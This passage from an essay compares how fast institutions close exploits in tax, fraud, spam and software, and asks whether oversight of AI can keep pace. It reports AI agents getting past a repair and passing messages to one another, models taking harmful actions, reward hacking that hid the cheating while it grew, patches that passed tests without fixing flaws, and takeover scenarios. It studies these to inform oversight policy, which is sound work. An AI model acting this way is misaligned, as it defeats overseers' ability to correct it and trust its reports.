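|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | growing backlog | moderate | attackers never use most flaws |
| Software flaws found by AI | growing backlog | high for reports, lower for real flaws | many reports went out unchecked |
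| Spam and phishing | tolerable level | high for spam, low for phishing | no recent count of phishing victims |
| Payment fraud | tolerable level for cards, rising losses from scams | moderate | victims report some scams years later |
| Search rankings | tolerable level | low | the best data cover one year of product searches |
| British tax schemes | tolerable level | moderate | HMRC rates its own estimate as very uncertain |
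| Dividend tax refunds | eliminated in their main forms | moderate | trades outside the lending market leave fewer traces |
| AI systems | tolerable level for cheating in training, unclear for break-ins | low | companies choose what to disclose |

Britain has also nearly eliminated fraud with copied bank cards. As with the double refunds, this took a structural fix and many years. Keeping an exploit at a tolerable level takes continuous work. Spam, for example, would return within days if providers stopped retraining their filters. The institution usually decides what is tolerable, and a bank may accept a fraud rate that is ruinous for some of its customers.

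The backlog of software flaws seems to be growing even though organisations are patching more. Figures in Security Point Break (2026) imply that the number of recorded flaws on the machines in Verizon's data rose by 78 per cent in a single year. That number counts weaknesses rather than working exploits, but organisations have also fallen behind on flaws that attackers do use.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

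Kane built a general theory of this contest from the history of American banking. He called it the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's idea that conflict between a thesis and an antithesis produces a synthesis, which people then challenge. A rule burdens the firms it covers, so they avoid it, as in tax avoidance, by following its words while frustrating its purpose. The regulator then writes a new rule, which Kane calls reregulation, and the conflict starts again. Kane holds that this process has "no stationary equilibrium". Firms avoid rules quickly, but reregulation usually takes a long time.

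A rule can also fail without anyone finding a gap in its wording, if technology makes avoidance cheaper. In Kane's numerical example, a rule forbids firms to sell two financial products together. Producing them separately costs 10 and producing them jointly costs 8, but getting round the rule costs another 3. Joint production therefore costs 11, so firms obey. If computers cut the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2, the total falls to 9 and firms stop obeying. The regulator has to notice the change and raise the cost of avoidance just to keep the rule working.

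Kane expected regulators to be slow to patch exploits because agency heads serve short terms under political constraints, while a firm's manager who reacts late loses money. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he argued that faster and less predictable change widens the gap, because firms respond sooner and regulators respond later.

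*On the Timeliness of Tax Reform* (Hines, 2002) describes an example of this cycle in American tax law. A 1981 law let owners of new commercial buildings deduct the cost over 15 years instead of 48. Investors began selling buildings to one another after a few years so that each new owner could restart the deductions. Congress lengthened the period to 18 years in 1984 and 19 in 1985, which made the resales less profitable but still allowed them. In 1986 it replaced the whole system and removed the incentive to resell.

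Kane's claim about speed holds in several of the eight cases. Phishers replace an address in less time than it takes to detect one, British promoters moved clients to a new company while HMRC spent months on its next notice, and OpenAI's agents needed two days to get past a repair that had taken six weeks. The eight-day tax fix and Google's 2019 action on rented sections, which may have worked for years, count against the claim.

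His explanation for the lag fits OpenAI and Google less well. Both are profit-seeking firms with no elections to worry about, yet they were still slower than the optimizers they were trying to control. Part of the delay must come from the work itself. The defender has to notice the exploit, understand it and protect legitimate users, while an exploiter only has to find something that works.

The claim that there is no equilibrium is harder to test. Double refunds in Germany and copied cards in Britain have not returned on a large scale, which seems to be evidence against it. Kane could reply that the conflict moved to cum-cum trades and to scams. But almost any history would fit the theory if every later exploit counted as the next round of the same conflict.

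### Later evidence on regulatory lag

Garriga (2011), in *Regulatory Lags, Liberalization, and Vulnerability to Systemic Banking Crises*, tested part of Kane's theory on countries around the world. She defined regulatory lag as the time since a country last reformed its safety rules for banks, and expected longer lags to give banks more time to find risky activities that regulators hadn't foreseen. The rival view was that longer lags help because supervisors have time to learn to apply the rules. The published version, *Regulatory lags, liberalization, and vulnerability to banking crises* (2017), covers 1974 to 2005 and supports Kane's view. Longer lags went with a higher risk of a banking crisis, though the effect was weaker where governments had freed financial markets the most.

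This evidence is useful but indirect. The measure counts years since the last reform, not the time from a known exploit to its patch, so a country whose rules still work well can have a long lag. Governments also tend to reform after a crisis, when another is unlikely to begin immediately, and that alone could produce some of the association.

### When a fast patch encourages new exploits

Hines concludes that a slow response to new ways of avoiding tax is often more efficient, because a quick patch that lets the inventor continue rewards people for being first. Suppose a firm would have to spend $1 million to invent a way of saving $2 million in tax. If competitors can copy the method for free, competition pushes down prices until customers get the benefit. The firm would never recover its $1 million, so it doesn't invent the method. But if the government bans the method for newcomers as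 soon as it appears and lets the inventor continue, the inventor keeps the whole $2 million.

The argument holds only if the inventor of a tax-avoidance scheme keeps the gain. Hines counted 83 provisions in the American tax reform of 1986 that Congress justified partly as curbs on avoidance. Only nine let existing users keep their benefits. Another 69 ended the benefits for the future but left past tax bills alone, and five applied retroactively. An inventor could still profit before a ban, but usually not afterwards. Hines also weighs lost tax against wasted effort in his model, so delay looks less harmful than it would for phishing or fraud, where each extra day brings new victims.

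### How the choice of cases may mislead

Someone recorded the dates in all eight cases, which people mostly do after a failure, so the cases are not a random sample of exploits. Cum-ex trading led to a parliamentary inquiry, and the attack on Hugging Face brought in outside investigators. Nobody writes a study when a clerk notices a trick and stops it the same afternoon. Leaving out such quick fixes makes institutions look slower, and exploits more persistent, than they typically are, as happens in studies that count only attacked flaws.

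Other omissions may make the measured times too short. Exploits that nobody has noticed may have the longest exposure windows. The institutions in the table are also mostly large and well funded, and a small bank or a poor country's tax office would probably take longer. Overall, the measured times could be too long or too short. The recorded outcomes are more likely to be worse than is typical, because researchers have little to study when a contest ends early.

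The eight cases give a partly independent check on Kane's theory, because he developed it in banking supervision, which is not among them. But it is hard to compare causes across the cases, because the same institution often has several advantages. Google, for instance, can both see an exploit and change the rule. The Chilean trial avoided this problem by randomly varying inspections across nearly all the street markets in five regions. A similar trial of patching speed would have to delay some patches on purpose, which few institutions would accept.

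## Whether oversight can keep pace with capable optimizers

AI companies already rely on adaptive oversight. They watch how their models behave and change the tests, the monitoring or the training when they find a problem. Several writers have given reasons to think that this will stop working as models become more capable. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions already take longer to close exploits than people take to find them.
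2. AI speeds up the search for exploits.
3. Some of the steps in patching stay at human speed.
4. Some harms cannot be undone.
5. Correcting exploits after someone has used them will therefore fail in the end.

### The case that correction will fail

Schneier argued in 2021 that society's ways of dealing with exploits date from when only humans looked for them, and work at a human pace. He imagined giving an AI the whole US tax code and telling it to minimise the tax owed. He thought it might find dozens of new loopholes or thousands, and that no government could deal with even hundreds. He also expected AI to find financial exploits too complicated for people ever to notice.

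Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) why correcting AI systems might work for years and then stop working. People often can't measure what they want, so they measure something close to it. A police force that has to reduce reported crime, for example, can prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them. Christiano expected people to cope "for a while" by noticing such problems, improving the measure and banning the worst abuses. But he thought that as AI systems became more complex, people would no longer understand them well enough to work out fixes. They would have to use trial and error, and judge the results by another imperfect measure.

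Christiano also worried that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would behave well as long as doing so kept it in use, so rewarding good behaviour would also reward pretence. Overseers can suppress these systems only while they understand more than the systems do. They could use AI to help, but that AI might also seek influence.

He was more pessimistic in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He also thought that AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. *Expert warns AI could create confusion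 to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough."

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosted the lectures, compared the task to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano's odds are his personal judgement, and there is no record of earlier takeovers to check them against.

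### The case that oversight can cope

Email, bank cards and search engines have survived decades of constant exploitation. Their operators usually patch exploits more slowly than attackers find them, but they keep losses at a level that most users accept. This is the best evidence against pessimism about oversight, because it shows that an institution can patch each exploit late and still do its job.

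*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) claims more broadly that new technology seldom gives attackers or defenders a lasting advantage. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that conflict deaths, which Tabarrok used as evidence, don't measure this balance. The objection is sound, because if fewer people wanted to fight, the death rate could stay level even as attacking became easier.

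*a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of a large advantage for attackers to predictions that oil shortages would cause civilisation to collapse. Rising oil prices gave people a reason to find more oil and use less of it, and rising losses might likewise draw money into defence. British banks, for example, invested more in preventing scams once they had to reimburse victims. But this adjustment takes time, and it works only if the people who could prevent the losses also pay for them.

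Defenders can also use AI. Schneier expected defence to win in the long run, because a software company could search its code for flaws before releasing it and legislators could test a tax bill for loopholes before passing it. But he thought the transition would be dangerous, because old software and old laws would still be full of exploitable flaws.

AI companies have a further advantage over a tax office or a bank because they own the optimizer. They can rerun its decisions, search its records, retrain it or shut it down. These methods are fast but incomplete. When Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 incidents, its newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs.

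### Whether more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favoured the attacker at first and the defender once investment was high enough.

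A simplified example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. If defenders patch every flaw they find, attackers can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws. The last column shows the result if defenders patch only half the flaws they find.

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Usable if defenders patch all they find | Usable if defenders patch half |
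|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 99 | about 1 | about 50 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, more searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and hurts them after that. If defenders patch half or less of what they find, more searching always helps attackers. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for about 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Many of those reports were recent or unchecked, so the share of real flaws that maintainers eventually patch will be higher. But the example suggests that defenders can't rely on better searching alone.

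The example also assumes a fixed supply of flaws, but new code keeps adding more. The study of OpenBSD found that old flaws do run out, but slowly. AI companies may not get even this slow improvement, because a new model can find exploits in tests where earlier models found none.

### How far human steps limit a patch

Verizon reported a median of 43 days to fix flaws under attack. Suppose, for illustration, that writing the fix takes 3 of those days and testing and approving it takes 40. If AI writes the fix instantly, the process still takes 40 days, only 7 per cent less. If AI also finds exploits ten times as fast, Little's law implies that the number of exploits open at once will rise to about 9.3 times its earlier level. To keep that number steady, testing and approval would have to take 4.3 days.

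The 40 days could also grow, because more fixes would be waiting for the same people to check them.

Still, people can remove some of these steps. Chrome installs its own updates, and American federal agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, consider letting customers patch software without the vendor's approval, which they note raises questions about whether the patch is correct, whether other programs will still work and who is liable if it fails. Institutions added most of the slow steps to answer such questions, and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 happened when a faulty update went out without them.

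In AI companies, the slow step has been recognising that a problem is serious. OpenAI left its agents' first message board running for more than five weeks after a team noticed it, and writing a repair faster would have saved little of that time. The company's new deadlines for pausing activity after serious alerts address that delay, because staff can stop a system before they understand what it is doing.

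### Using AI to repair AI

AI can most easily take over repairs that can be scored, because a program can try a change, measure the result and try again. In DARPA's contest, AI systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a software patch.

But an optimizer can also exploit a score. Mierczuk and colleagues found AI-written patches that passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. In Google's accidental training run, a penalty for cheating cut the model's mentions of cheating by more than half, while signs of actual cheating increased. An automated researcher that tracked only the mentions would have counted the penalty as a success.

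AI companies also plan to use AI to speed up safety research, which is harder to score because researchers have to choose what to work on and get no immediate measure of whether they chose well. According to Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will themselves work out how to control a superintelligence while AI is improving rapidly.

The forecaster Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Even with such help, he doubts that anyone is only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

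AI may produce fixes faster than people can tell which are worth adopting. Open-source maintainers already have this problem with AI-written vulnerability reports.

### Repeated harms and irreversible ones

For card fraud or phishing, the total harm is roughly the number of new exploits multiplied by the average time each stays open and the harm it does per day, so halving the average time halves the harm. A late patch is still worth having, and the institution learns something from every loss.

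Irreversible harm is different, because patching an exploit after its first success may be too late. The extreme case is a takeover of the kind Christiano describes. A more ordinary case is the theft of a model's weights, since the company can't get the copy back.

Suppose each new exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster before anyone patches it. With 100 exploits a year, the annual chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 1,000 exploits a year, it is 63 per cent. If overseers then cut the time each exploit stays unpatched to a tenth, and the risk from each exploit falls in proportion, the chance returns to about 10 per cent.

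Speed therefore still helps, but less reliably than it does with repeated harms. An exploit that does all its damage in the first minute is equally dangerous whether the window is one day or one month. The few flaws that defenders miss also matter more. In the earlier example, when both sides found 99 per cent of the flaws and defenders patched everything they found, attackers still had a better than even chance of holding at least one usable flaw. A bank could tolerate that risk, but a company guarding the weights of a dangerous model could not.

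The pessimistic conclusion is therefore too strong for harms that people can absorb and repair, but convincing for irreversible ones, unless smaller failures give enough warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the attack on Hugging Face as such a warning. He writes that a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

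Christiano doubts that warnings will keep coming. If developers fix small failures well, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would persuade people to act. A system that seeks influence would also have reason to behave well until people could no longer recover from its misbehaviour, and models can already recognise when someone is testing them. The agents of 2026 were not that careful, and left their messages on a shared server where OpenAI's staff could read them.

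### Slowing the optimizer

Overseers who can't patch faster can try to slow down the systems they oversee. Under adaptive oversight, an exploit keeps working while the institution decides how to respond. Under a waiting period or an approval requirement, the developer waits instead. Denmark did something similar when it stopped paying dividend tax refunds and then took seven months to bring in new rules.

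The mildest version is staged release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before attackers had anything as capable, and has since paused some model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Staged release delays misuse by outsiders but does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company, as OpenAI's did.

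In his September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show plenty of it, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

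In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier to improve the abilities of later ones.

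Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of both steps. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI progress speeds up further progress.

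Two weeks is also short compared with how long AI companies have taken to deal with problems. OpenAI took about two weeks just to notice the first message board, and about ten weeks to permanently stop the agents from communicating. During a 14-day wait, a company might discover that something is wrong with a model, but it would rarely have time to fix it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Lifland estimates that this wait would postpone the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, even on the generous assumption that it covered every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He lists these limits alongside compulsory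 risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

A government with these powers would still have to judge which models are dangerous. Lifland expects its decisions to be contested because so little is known about measuring the risk, but he prefers this to letting companies judge their own products. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Slowness matters less if an agency has to approve models before release than if it has to catch dangerous ones afterwards, but slow approvals also delay the benefits to the public. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes that loss seriously.

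### Who supports slowing down, and who objects

Many people who build these systems want the option to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed Dario Amodei's September essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

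Christiano goes further than Amodei and wants companies to stop training bigger and smarter models now, until they and governments have built the means to slow down later. In the interview with Patel, he argued that companies should also pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a powerful system, and then slowing down would be too risky for American companies, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

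Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees on both points. He thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed.

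Other critics doubt the companies more than the idea. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the proposed law but calls Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". It also objects that Anthropic's effort to lead the industry pushes rivals to go faster. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

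Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei's concerns did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them, whereas evaluators invited by a company can only report what they find.
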